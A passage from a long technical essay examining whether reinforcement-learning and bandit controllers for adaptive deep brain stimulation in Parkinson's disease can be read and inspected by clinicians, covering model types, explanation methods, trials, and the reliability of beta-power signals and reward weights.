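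Which of the four a clinician needs depends on the clinical problem. If a patient phones about slurred speech, the clinician needs the present setting first. To know what the device would do when the morning dose wears off, the clinician needs the rule. The learned values show which alternatives score highly. Only the process of change shows whether the device might later return to the troublesome setting, and this is the part that T3P's published description leaves incomplete.

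### Readable but hard to predict

Even a clinician who knows the rule and the values can't always predict the next action. In T3P's first round after it has tried every setting, the chance that it chooses the top-ranked setting is 0.8 + 0.2/25, or about 81%. Once exploration ends, the controller is fully predictable until new rewards change the ranking.

How soon that happens depends on the trial counts. In the five-setting example above, 155 Hz at 1,000 leads with an average of −0.22 after three trials, and the runner-up averages −0.24, so a single reward below −0.30 would put the runner-up in front. If the leader had the same average after an hour of use, the switch would take at least 110 consecutive seconds at the lowest possible reward, −0.9. A display that showed the two averages but not the counts would look identical in both cases.

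Some bandits stay random on purpose. Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, designed one for HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests physical activity to people recovering from heart trouble. At each decision point the app either sends a suggestion or doesn't. The probability of sending one is

P(send) = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

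Each x is a measurement, such as the weather or how busy the user's calendar is, and each θ is a learned coefficient. A positive coefficient means the measurement makes a suggestion more likely, and a larger one means a stronger influence when the measurements are on comparable scales. The method also gives confidence intervals for the coefficients. If the interval for a location variable includes zero, for example, the designers might stop tracking location to save the phone's battery.

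A stimulator could use the same formula to choose between a lower and a higher current. Suppose, to invent an example, that

z = −0.5 + 1.5 × (beta power) − 0.8 × (recent dose)

where beta power is in standard deviations above the patient's average, and "recent dose" is 1 if the patient took medication in the last two hours and 0 otherwise. With beta power one standard deviation above average and no recent dose, z is 1.0 and the chance of the higher current is 73%. A recent dose lowers it to 55%. A neurologist could probably read this more easily than T3P's table, because it relates the treatment to the patient's condition. But the neurologist's best guess about the next action would still be wrong 27% of the time in one case and 45% in the other.

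Lei and colleagues keep their policy random because people start to ignore prompts that come too predictably. They penalise large coefficients so that, in most situations, both options keep a minimum probability. They prove for a simple case that, without such a limit, some policy with no randomness would earn the highest average reward. With the penalty, if the treatment makes no difference, the best coefficients are all zero and the app chooses each option with equal probability. A reader could also see from those coefficients that neither option had proved better, whereas T3P would still select one as better.

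Their method also has good algorithmic transparency, because they prove that its estimates approach the right values as data accumulate. The proof assumes that a choice doesn't affect later measurements. That may be reasonable for weather and calendars, but a stimulator is meant to change beta power, so the guarantee wouldn't carry over without further work. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not patients.

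The weights of a trained deep network such as TD3 mean little to a reader, but as long as they stay fixed, the same six features always produce the same frequency and amplitude. An engineer can therefore run the network to find out what the device would do in a given state. If premise 1 is about prediction, a frozen network may satisfy it better than a readable bandit that is still exploring.

### A bandit with a neural network inside

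ε-NeuralTS chooses a frequency from 0 to 180 Hz in steps of 15, based on the recent history of beta power. Its network has three layers of 32 units. With 13 frequencies and only one beta reading in the history, a network of that shape would have about 2,500 weights, and each further reading would add 416. The algorithm also needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. In its published form it works this out from a square matrix with one row and one column for every weight, which even in the smallest case means more than six million entries.

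In ε-NeuralTS, ε is the chance that the controller adds noise to an estimated reward before comparing the frequencies, whereas in T3P it is the chance of picking a setting at random. The noise is larger where the controller is less certain, and the main experiments used an ε of 0.8. In the pseudocode, each frequency gets its own random draw, so all 13 estimates would be noise-free about once in 1.2 billion choices. The accompanying text could also mean one draw per round, which would make a fifth of all choices noise-free. A clinician would therefore get very different answers about how often the device experiments, depending on the reading.

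A display could show this controller's 13 estimated rewards at any moment, along with their uncertainties, which T3P doesn't calculate. This value table would be easy to read but valid for only two seconds, until the next beta readings produced a new one. To know how the device behaves across a whole day, a clinician would need the table for every likely history of beta power, and those tables exist only implicitly in the weights.

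In exchange, the controller can respond to changes in the signal. In a simulated brain, it brought beta power close to the healthy level, while fixed stimulation at the same average frequency of 90 Hz left beta power higher. The two methods did about equally well on a more direct measure, the share of wrong responses in the simulated thalamus.

A linear contextual bandit would be easier to read, but linear versions did worst in the same set of simulations, on both reward and thalamic errors. Gupta and colleagues found that neural bandits did worse than simple ones, probably because a network needs more data. The two results are compatible because the best bandit in Gupta and colleagues' tests ignores context altogether. They suggest that how much performance is lost by choosing a readable controller depends on the task, though all the evidence comes from computer models.

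### Eight inputs and a straight line

The Summit RC+S, Medtronic's research stimulator, is a useful test of whether a simple formula is enough. It doesn't learn by itself, but its detector is linear and can take several inputs. Schopp, D’Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, describe it as an eight-dimensional linear support vector machine, while Prosky, Cagle and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Closed-Loop Strategies for Deep Brain Stimulation*, call it a linear discriminant. Those are two methods of finding the weights. In use, either one gives a weighted sum:

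score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

Each x is the power of the brain signal in one frequency band at one recording site. The device compares the score with one or two thresholds to select the stimulation.

A weighted sum of eight inputs is easily simulatable by Lipton's definition, since a person with a calculator needs only eight multiplications and seven additions, but it is much harder to picture. With two inputs, a clinician can plot one against the other and draw the line that separates severe symptoms from mild ones. With eight, it would take 28 plots to show every pair, and none would show the actual boundary, because the position of the line in each plot depends on the other six inputs.

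The individual weights can also be misleading. Lipton points out that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Power in neighbouring frequency bands often rises and falls together, so the sign of a weight in a brain-signal detector could easily reverse in a similar way. *Analysis-rcs-data*, which describes software for this device, reports that the settings of the onboard frequency analysis change the values that reach the detector. The same eight weights can therefore mean different things in two patients whose settings differ.

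Prosky and colleagues, who worked with six chronic-pain patients using the RC+S or an earlier model, suggest a more practical way to read the detector. The clinician looks at how the score moves over many hours and sets the threshold at a percentile of past scores. If the threshold is at the 50th percentile, the score should be above it about half the time. The clinician doesn't need to understand the weights to do this, but does need fresh recordings when the signals drift. The threshold is the part that most often needs updating.

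Devices don't have to use all eight inputs. *Sleep-Aware Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Control* describes four people with Parkinson's disease who used RC+S detectors at home. The daytime detector followed a narrow band of faster activity in the motor cortex, and in one example it lowered the current from 3.2 to 2.6 milliamps when that activity was high. Because it uses one main signal and two currents, this detector is about as easy to follow as the approved threshold device.

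### Long tables and small networks

If a bandit also chose the contact and the pulse width, with ten options for each of the four parameters, it would have 10,000 arms. Each row would still be easy to understand, but at two seconds a row, a clinician would need more than five and a half hours to read them all. Sorting the rows helps, since the top ten are enough to see what the device will do next. Sorting doesn't help much with a contextual table of the same size, such as one with 25 settings for each of 400 brain states, because every state has its own top row.

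Lipton noted that simulatability could refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. A deep decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows only one path. He concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A very small network makes the point clearly. Suppose its only input is beta power b, in arbitrary units, and its output is a current in milliamps:

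current = 1 + 2 × max(0, b − 0.5) − 2 × max(0, b − 1.5)

This is a neural network with two hidden units. Its output is 1 milliamp up to b = 0.5, rises steadily to 3 milliamps at b = 1.5, and then stays constant. A clinician would recognise its graph as a ramp between a lower and an upper limit. Even if the network had a million weights, an engineer could calculate its output at a thousand values of b and plot the curve without looking at the weights.

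The plot becomes impractical as inputs are added. With ten levels for each input, one input gives ten cases to check, TD3's six features give a million, and eight inputs give 100 million. A linear rule remains easier to inspect than a network as inputs are added, because each weight has the same effect whatever the values of the inputs. The type of model therefore matters most when there are many inputs.

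Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured some of these effects. They copied deep RL policies for games and simulated robots into about 40,000 small decision trees, linear rules and networks, and rewrote each copy as a plain sequence of arithmetic steps. They then measured how long a computer took to choose one action and how much space the policy took up. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and performance was a network for a Moon-landing game and a tree for Pong.

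Of the task features used to predict the scores, the number of inputs was the most informative, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for time and 36% for size. The number of actions accounted for only 1% to 2%, but the tasks had between 2 and 452 inputs and no more than 18 actions, so this may understate the effect of a long list of arms. No people took part, and a computer's running time is only a rough guide to what a neurologist would find easy.

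Premise 1 therefore needs narrower wording. A clinician can read a short value table, or a linear rule with a few familiar inputs, but not every bandit takes one of these forms. Gupta and colleagues describe bandits as working without neural networks, yet they list a neural bandit among the common types and test two of them. A controller is a bandit because it ignores how one choice affects the next situation, and this doesn't necessarily make it readable. A reinforcement-learning controller that does look ahead can also store its values in a table. With four levels of beta power and five settings, that table would have 20 entries, fewer than T3P's. A designer who chooses a bandit only because clinicians can read it may be giving up the ability to look ahead without making the controller easier to read.

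## Whether deep-network controllers can be inspected

The second premise is that a clinician cannot read a deep network's rule or its learned values. Gupta and colleagues treat this as obvious, and say they used a simulated brain partly because a "black box" is difficult to test on living ones. But the network they chose as the main comparison for the bandit has only six inputs and two outputs, all named, so the premise is worth checking for this network.

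### How the TD3 controller works

The controller in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* repeats the same cycle every 100 milliseconds. It first reduces the latest stretch of simulated brain activity to six numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- the standard deviation of a synaptic signal in the internal globus pallidus
- the "activity" of that signal, which is its variance
- its "mobility", which is higher when the signal changes quickly
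- its "complexity", which is higher when the signal is less like a smooth wave
- beta power in the same region
- the sample entropy of the subthalamic nucleus, which is low when activity keeps repeating itself, as it does in the Parkinson's model

A network called the actor takes these six numbers and outputs two more, each between −1 and 1. The device converts the two outputs to a frequency from 0 to 185 Hz and an amplitude from 0 to 5,000 microamps per square centimetre.

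Training also uses two other networks, called critics. Each takes the six features and a proposed frequency and amplitude, and estimates the total reward that would follow. Training uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the reward, and adjusts the actor towards settings that the critics score highly. Each training episode lasted one second, or ten choices, so no episode included effects that take longer to appear, although looking ahead is supposed to be deep RL's advantage over a bandit.

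### What the weights reveal

Gao and colleagues used a related actor-critic design in patients. Their actor has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and one output, for a total of 125,001 adjustable numbers. An engineer can run the network and can also check whether all the weights leading from an input are zero, which would mean that the network ignores that input.

A clinician can learn almost nothing about treatment from a single weight, however. A large positive weight on beta power in the first layer may raise or lower the current, depending on the layers after it. The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the policy unchanged, so two networks with very different lists of weights can behave identically. Comparing a controller's outputs is therefore a better way to find out how it changed between two visits than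 comparing its weights.

The critics are more useful to a clinician than the actor. An engineer could enter the patient's current brain state with each of T3P's 31 settings and rank the resulting estimates, much like a value table, so it is too strong to claim that a deep controller has no readable values. Gupta and colleagues object that a network which turns a state directly into an action has no obvious second choice, but this applies only to the actor. The ranking would hold only for that brain state, and it might be wrong because critics learn from the settings the controller tried and can misjudge the rest.

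### Plotting the output

Ravivarapu and colleagues describe a deep controller, tested only in simulation, whose networks use average beta power over a recent window to decide whether to deliver a pulse. After training, a single curve of the probability of a pulse against average beta power would show the whole policy. A steep rise at one point would mean the network had learned a threshold.

TD3 has too many inputs to plot as one curve, but an engineer could plot its output against one feature while holding the other five constant. Such a plot can mislead, because higher beta power might raise the current when entropy is low but have no effect when entropy is high. Some plots would also include impossible inputs. As the paper defines them, the first two features are the signal's standard deviation and variance. Before scaling, the variance is the square of the standard deviation, so no real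 brain signal could change one while the other stayed constant.

Replaying recorded brain activity through a network avoids testing it on impossible inputs. Gao and colleagues' controller takes in the last 20 seconds of beta power as ten readings, so an engineer could feed it a recording made as medication wears off and plot the current it would choose. But the recording contains the brain's response to the current the patient actually received. The replay therefore shows the network's next choice reliably, and its choices over the rest of the session only if the current it chose would have had similar effects to the one the patient received.

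### Ranking the inputs

The most common ranking method is SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It divides the difference between one particular output and the average output among the inputs. For instance, suppose that a controller delivers 2.0 milliamps on average and 3.0 now. If beta power alone were known, the expected output would be 2.6; if entropy alone were known, it would be 2.2. SHAP averages what each input adds when it becomes known first and when it becomes known second:

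beta power: [(2.6 − 2.0) + (3.0 − 2.2)] / 2 = 0.7

entropy: [(2.2 − 2.0) + (3.0 − 2.6)] / 2 = 0.3

The two shares add up to the extra milliamp. Six inputs have 64 possible combinations, so a computer can do the full calculation for TD3. With many more inputs, it has to use a sample of the combinations, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for industrial air compressors. It averages each input's score over many cases to find the important inputs, plots each input's score against its value to look for physically implausible patterns, and breaks down single decisions as in the example above. A clinic could use all three methods. The plots are probably the most informative, because an average rank doesn't show whether higher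 beta power raises or lowers the current. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of importance maps, which show the inputs that affect a decision but not how the policy uses them.

A ranking can also credit an input that makes no difference to the choice of action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the best move is north from every position, so knowing the position cannot improve the result. Shapley values for the predicted reward still credit one of the coordinates. In a stimulator, an input might strongly affect how much reward the critics expect without affecting the choice of current, so a clinician would need to know whether the display was explaining the expected reward or the choice of current.

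TD3's duplicated feature also complicates SHAP. Versions of SHAP that account for correlations between inputs give the standard deviation and the variance the same credit, even if the network ignores one of them, because each determines the other. Versions that treat the inputs as independent can distinguish the two, but only by feeding the network impossible combinations of values.

Even a sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that a policy is safe. *ALPACA* (2026) describes policies that learned to treat simulated Alzheimer's patients. Averaged over four policies, the chance of withholding treatment rose with better memory scores and a better-preserved brain, as a doctor might hope. The policies also favoured treatment less when tau, a protein associated with the disease, was high. The paper interprets this as a learned "treatment window" and as evidence that the policies were not exploiting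 flaws in the reward. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if a policy had learned to withhold treatment from the sickest patients because treating them seldom increased its reward.

### Imitating the network with a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether beta power is above 0.6, and ends each branch with an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for turning a trained network into such a tree:

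1. Let the network control the task, and record the situations that arise and what it does in each.
2. Draw a sample of these situations, favouring those in which the worst action would cost the most reward.
3. Fit a tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree control the task, look up what the network would have done in each new situation, and add these cases to the records.
5. Repeat the sampling, fitting and recording many times, and keep the tree that performs best.

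The fourth step is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. The weighting in the second step makes the tree most accurate where mistakes matter most. For a stimulator, whether the tree raised the current when a dose of medication wore off would matter much more than which of two similar currents it chose while symptoms were steady.

The size of the tree depends on the task. In this table a node is either a question or a final action.

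| Task | Nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | Perfect score, like the network's |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | Perfect score, with a hidden flaw |
| Atari Pong | 769 | Perfect score, like the network's |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014, against 4,189 for the network |

Most clinicians could read a decision tree with three nodes but not one with 769. Kohler and colleagues say that VIPER's trees have too many rules to count as interpretable. Their own method limits the tree's size and allows tests that compare two inputs, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but failed to control two simulated walking robots.

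The flaw in the 31-node tree shows why it matters whether the tree explains the network or replaces it. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The original network did not make this mistake, so the tree would have misled someone reading it to learn about the network. But Bastani and colleagues found the flaw with software that searches a tree for failures, fixed it by adding one question at the top, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. They note that they could not tell whether the network had flaws of its own.

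They also measured how far the inputs could shift before the action changed. A clinician might likewise ask how far beta power could shift before the controller changed the current. For the tree, the calculation took under three seconds in each of five situations. For a comparable network, the software of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

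A tree copies the network only in states covered by the tree's data. Qian and colleagues fit theirs to all the states the network visits, so the copy should be accurate on ordinary days. It could still be wrong during a fever or after a lead has moved, if the records contain no such cases.

Nobody seems to have published an input ranking or an imitation tree for a stimulation controller. The closest thing is Gao and colleagues' use of distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. The small network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and 441 parameters, compared with 125,001 in the original. They did this for speed, and the individual parameters are no easier to interpret. But the small network did about as well in patients, which suggests that the policy was much simpler than the large network's size implied, and that a tree of moderate size might have been enough to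 imitate it.

### Clinical review of recommendations

Clinicians have examined the recommendations of learned policies more extensively in intensive care than in brain stimulation. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained deep networks on records of 1,118 admissions of Covid-19 patients. The networks used 158 features to choose a ventilator's air pressure and oxygen level. Each network estimated a value for every combination of pressure and oxygen, producing a ranked list of these combinations for each patient at each hour.

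Roggeveen and colleagues screened 138,240 policies using checks that did not require reading the networks' weights. When scored on past records, 17,182 policies did well, but 44% of these no longer did well after the researchers changed the balance between short-term goals, such as oxygen levels, and final outcomes, such as survival. Plots of the estimated values for the remaining policies showed that one policy in the top tenth was biased against a combination of medium-high pressure and high oxygen. The researchers say this could disqualify it from clinical use.

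They also propose an alert based on "delta-Q", the network's value for its own choice minus its value for the doctor's choice. Delta-Q is never negative for a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, because the same network values both choices. It may help a doctor notice a disagreement, but it cannot show which choice is right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, avoided deep networks so that doctors could review everything. They searched the records for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom doctors had treated differently. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 "decision regions", with four possible treatments in each. In the two regions with the most severe cases, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment at all. This may be because treatment did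 little for these patients, or because doctors tend to hold back when they expect a patient to die. Zhang and colleagues flagged the advice for further investigation. A forecast of average results probably would not have drawn attention to it.

A stimulator would be harder to review in this way. Doctors adjust a ventilator every few hours and can judge whether a setting is right. TD3 would choose a current ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day, and no neurologist has a view on what each choice should be. Reviewers would have to look at summaries, such as the average current in the hour after each dose. Published inspections of stimulation controllers consist mostly of figures like TD3's average frequency and amplitude.

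### Forecasting a policy from old records

The forecasts that Gao and colleagues would give clinicians as justification for a new controller come from a technique called offline policy evaluation.

Importance sampling, a standard method for forecasting how a new policy would perform, gives more weight to past sessions in which that policy would probably have made the same choices. A session's weight is the product of one factor per choice, which makes it so unstable that a single session can determine the forecast. The controller chose a current every two seconds, so a five-minute session contains 150 choices. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each recorded choice, the session's weight is 1.1¹⁵⁰, or about 1.6 million. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about one seven-millionth.

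Gao and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to simulate each patient. It learned from the recordings how beta power responds to the current, and how the course of a session relates to the patient's hand movements, tremor and satisfaction at the end. They ran each candidate policy in this simulator many times and averaged the rewards. With six policies per patient, these averages generally ranked the policies closer to their order by rewards recorded in the clinic than importance sampling or a newer variant of it did.

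This is useful for deciding what to try at the next visit. It works less well as a substitute for inspection, because it uses one opaque network to evaluate another, and the simulator has little data to go on when a policy uses currents that are rare in the records. Zhang and colleagues warn that promising scores of this kind don't guarantee that a treatment is effective or even safe.

### Tests on people

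Gao and colleagues' four patients came to the clinic about once a month. At each visit they tried two to four learned policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, separated by sessions of continuous stimulation. A tablet ran the network and sent each new current to the implant over Bluetooth. The network chose a fraction, from 0 to 1, of the patient's usual amplitude, so it could never exceed what a clinician had already set. The researchers retrained the policies between visits, starting with data from a controller that had picked currents at random above a safe minimum.

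The reward at each step was −0.3 times that fraction, with a further −1 if beta power was above a threshold. The reward did not include hand movements, tremor or satisfaction, so these served as an independent check on the result. The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous DBS, a statistically significant reduction in all four patients. The researchers found no significant difference on most of the other measures and conclude that the treatment was "non-inferior".

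That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. With so few patients and short sessions, a real loss of benefit could easily fail to reach significance. In a proper non-inferiority test, researchers set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the data rule it out. The large and small networks together controlled stimulation for 903 minutes, which means between 45 and 180 sessions. Even if none had been harmful, the true share of harmful sessions could be as high as 1.7% with 180 sessions or 6.7% with 45, at the 95% confidence level. These limits treat repeated sessions in the same four people as independent.

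In a human study of magnetic stimulation, Humaidan and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each option. The options were eight phases of a brain rhythm at which to deliver a pulse, and the reward depended on the size of the resulting twitch in a hand muscle. Over 400 trials, the goal was to make the twitch larger in some sessions and smaller in others. As the paper describes it, the network learned from pairs of an action and its reward, so the task was very close to an eight-armed bandit. The researchers found out what the network had learned by counting how often it chose each phase.

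Pulses at the learned phase increased the twitch when that was the goal. When the goal was a smaller twitch, the twitch was smaller than in the other condition but no smaller than before training. Half an hour later, it had grown in both conditions. Results varied widely between sessions with the same person. The study shows that a deep algorithm can learn from human responses within one session.

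Krigel (2026), in *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson’s Patients’ Every Step*, describes a newer kind of implant from the University of California, San Francisco, that detects the brain signal associated with a step and adjusts the stimulation within fractions of a second. As described, the implant relies on recognising a known signal, so it provides evidence that fast adaptation works in people, but little about policies learned from reward.

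### Is proof of benefit enough?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation of a black box would be the same as the original model, so nobody would need the original. She also doubts that readable models have to perform worse, because she finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are few and meaningful. For example, she says a handful of rules about age and past offences could match a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest. She proposes barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

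The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain lithium. Many convincing medical explanations have also turned out to be false. London concludes that careful testing of a system in its intended use protects patients better than an explanation does, and that insisting on explanations could deny patients a more accurate tool. DBS fits his argument because researchers still disagree about how it works.

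One objection to London is that a drug stays the same after the trial, while a learning controller changes. This objection mostly does not apply to a frozen network, because its designers can test one version, install it and test again before any update. It is stronger for T3P, which keeps learning inside the patient, so a trial could test its learning procedure but not its final table. Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium chooses the dose, whereas a controller sets the dose itself. A fixed upper limit like the one in Gao and colleagues' study reduces that worry but does not make the network easier to read.

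For a stimulator, Rudin's position would require designers to build the best readable rule they can, give it the same signals and reward as the network, and use the network only if it is clearly better. Her argument fits most of these controllers well because they work from beta power and a few related numbers. It would be harder to apply to a network that worked directly from the raw electrical recording. London's position would require a trial of the exact version that people would take home, with enough patients to measure symptoms and side effects over months.

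The two positions conflict only if a network treats patients better than any readable rule, and nobody has shown that. Gao and colleagues compared their networks with continuous stimulation, not with a threshold device, and T3P and TD3 were compared in a simulated brain with different rewards. Among adaptive controllers, the threshold device already on the market comes closest to satisfying both Rudin and London. Its rule is short, and *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* reports no serious adverse events caused by the device through long-term follow-up. T3P would satisfy Rudin's demand for a readable rule, but it lacks the patient data London would want.

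## What a readable rule leaves hidden: the brain signal and the reward

The third premise is that reading a controller's rule tells the clinician what the treatment will do. The approved threshold device allows a test of this in patients, because its rule is short and clinicians choose every number in it. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, the study of eight patients, the current stayed at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 hemispheres until the clinicians adjusted the thresholds at the first follow-up visit. On one patient's right side, they had to raise the two thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. Other problems after set-up included worse dyskinesia from too much stimulation and worse slurring of speech. The clinicians knew the rule but couldn't predict the signal it would receive once the patients were at home.

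### Two layers of opacity

In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) discuss their interviews with clinicians and propose the term "dual-layer opacity" for this kind of problem. When a program predicts a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and laboratory results, a doctor already knows what each input means, and only the model's reasoning is obscure. In neurotechnology, where their main example is closed-loop DBS, the inputs are obscure as well. Few clinicians are trained to read electrical waveforms or frequency spectra, and these signals don't point to a symptom the way high blood sugar points to the complications of diabetes.

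A bandit's algorithm is readable, but the brain signal it relies on remains opaque. A neurologist who reads "155 Hz, 1,000: −0.22" in T3P's table knows what 155 Hz means, but the −0.22 is harder to interpret because it mostly summarises a second of beta power. Many neurologists have had little practice with these signals, since the first stimulator approved for long-term recording outside epilepsy came out only in 2020, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues. This gap in knowledge may narrow with time.

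### From the electrode to one number

In Medtronic's Percept device, the lead records the voltage difference between two contacts. The device splits this signal into frequencies and measures the power in a 5 Hz-wide band around a peak the clinician has selected. For the long-term display, it stores ten-minute averages of this power, as Stanslaski and colleagues describe. T3P's whole search takes at most 94 seconds, which is less than a sixth of the time averaged into each point on that display.

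Other signals can contaminate the recording at the first step. *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose stimulator was on the left side of his chest. The recording showed 89 regular peaks a minute, which shrank when he raised his arms and moved the stimulator away from his heart. In single-threshold mode, his heartbeat kept triggering the stimulation. The long-term display might not have revealed this, because heart activity and beta power both fall at night and rise during the day. The clinicians had also chosen a band from about 9.2 to 14.2 Hz, so three-quarters of it lay below 13 Hz, the usual lower limit of beta.

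Sousa and Tinkhauser recommend the raised-arms test when clinicians set up an adaptive device, but one test may not be enough because artefacts can appear later. In *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* (2025), half of the participants with newer leads had heartbeat artefacts, which first appeared around month 15 in three of the four affected. Their leads were in the thalamus and passed through a fluid-filled space, so the rate may differ in Parkinson's disease.

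*Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson's disease patients* (2022) reports that head movements raised beta readings above resting levels across patients. It also describes a daily rhythm in beta power that heartbeat artefacts did not explain. If a patient turned their head for three seconds during T3P's first pass, three settings would get values that were too low, and most of those settings would never get a second trial. Beta power would also differ between a sweep at night and one at noon.

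The stimulation itself may be the most troublesome source of noise for a bandit. Strong pulses can add noise to the recording, and Feldmann and colleagues warn that this could distort the signal or falsely trigger an adaptive device. They saw no such effect at up to 3 milliamps, about half the level at which poorly matched contacts would cause it. Heartbeat noise affects every row of a value table, but noise that grew with amplitude would lower the values of only the strong settings, and more trials would not average out that bias.

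Even the measured effect of medication depends on how beta power is calculated. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond beta rhythms*, pooled recordings from 119 patients at several centres. The drug levodopa reduced low beta (13 to 20 Hz) by 0.41 standard deviations when it was measured as a share of total power, but by only 0.15 when it was measured in absolute units. Levodopa also raises power at lower frequencies, which shrinks beta's share of the total even where beta itself hardly changes.

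Current devices limit the effect of artifacts mainly by smoothing the signal, limiting the current and pausing between responses, which Koeglsperger and colleagues consider inadequate against movement. Gupta and colleagues' simulated brain has no heart or neck muscles, and they leave sensing noise to future work. They stimulate one nucleus and record from another, partly in the hope of a cleaner signal, but this would require a second electrode in a patient. A value table learned from heartbeats would be as readable as one learned from beta power, so a clinician might not notice the error by inspecting the table.

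### How well beta power tracks symptoms

A clean reading is useful only if it tracks the disease. Beta power probably does to some extent, since it falls with treatment, and *Subthalamic beta bursts correlate with dopamine-dependent motor symptoms in 106 Parkinson’s patients* (2023) supports the link in a fairly large group. Koeglsperger and colleagues estimate that beta activity explains about 17% to 20% of the differences in severity between patients.

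Gerster and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.26 between low beta and the total motor score across their pooled patients, or roughly 7% of the variance. The wider band from 13 to 30 Hz showed no significant correlation, and T3P uses an even wider one, from 13 to 35 Hz. They estimate that detecting the low-beta correlation reliably would require 116 patients, whereas the median earlier study had 13. About half of the nuclei had no distinct low-beta peak, although at least 88% had a peak somewhere between 8 and 35 Hz.

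These figures compare different people, while a controller has to follow one person through the day. Koeglsperger and colleagues make this point in defence of using beta. Gerster and colleagues came closer to this task by comparing the two sides of the brain in patients whose symptoms were worse on one side. Low-beta activity did not track the difference, but the overall strength of the non-rhythmic background activity did, with a correlation of about 0.4 both on and off medication. However, the study did not test beta over hours, and each patient was at rest with the stimulator off. Beta activity may also spread from one side to the other and hide a real difference.

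The timing of changes in beta power may also matter as much as its average. Beta power normally drops just before a movement, and in *Reduced pre-movement subthalamic beta desynchronization marks motor deficit in Parkinson's disease* (2026), patients with a smaller drop had worse motor scores. T3P's one-second average would blur this drop with the activity before and after it.

Beta power tracks slowness of movement best and stiffness somewhat less well. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, it does not measure tremor, nobody has a robust marker for freezing of gait, and the links with mood, thinking and sleep are weak and inconsistent. However, patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials of beta-driven devices. An imperfect signal may be good enough for adjusting the current within limits that a clinician has already tested, but ranking 31 settings is a more demanding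 task.

Beta power looks like a much better guide in simulations than in patients. *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* reports a correlation of 0.87 between beta power and the model's error index, the share of wrong responses in the simulated thalamus, which means beta power accounted for about 75% of the variance in that index. This figure isn't strictly comparable with those for patients, because it describes one model brain under random pulses. But Gupta and colleagues tested T3P on a closely related model, so their results are probably little help in estimating how often a high-ranking setting would work poorly for a patient.

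### What the reward counts

T3P combines three quantities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

reward = −0.7 × beta power + 0.1 × time without current − 0.2 × current strength

The reward does not include speech, gait, mood or discomfort. Two settings with equal beta power and current get the same score even if one slurs the patient's speech, although the patient can reject a setting after the bandit has chosen it. The penalty on current gives some indirect protection, because side effects tend to increase with current. But the penalty is the same for everyone, and the current at which side effects begin differs from patient to patient.

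The weights decide which setting counts as best. In this invented example, setting A suppresses beta power more and setting B uses less current.

| | Beta power | Time without current | Current strength | Reward at −0.7, 0.1, −0.2 | Reward at −0.8, 0.1, −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.195 | **−0.185** |
| Setting B | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.10 | **−0.191** | −0.219 |

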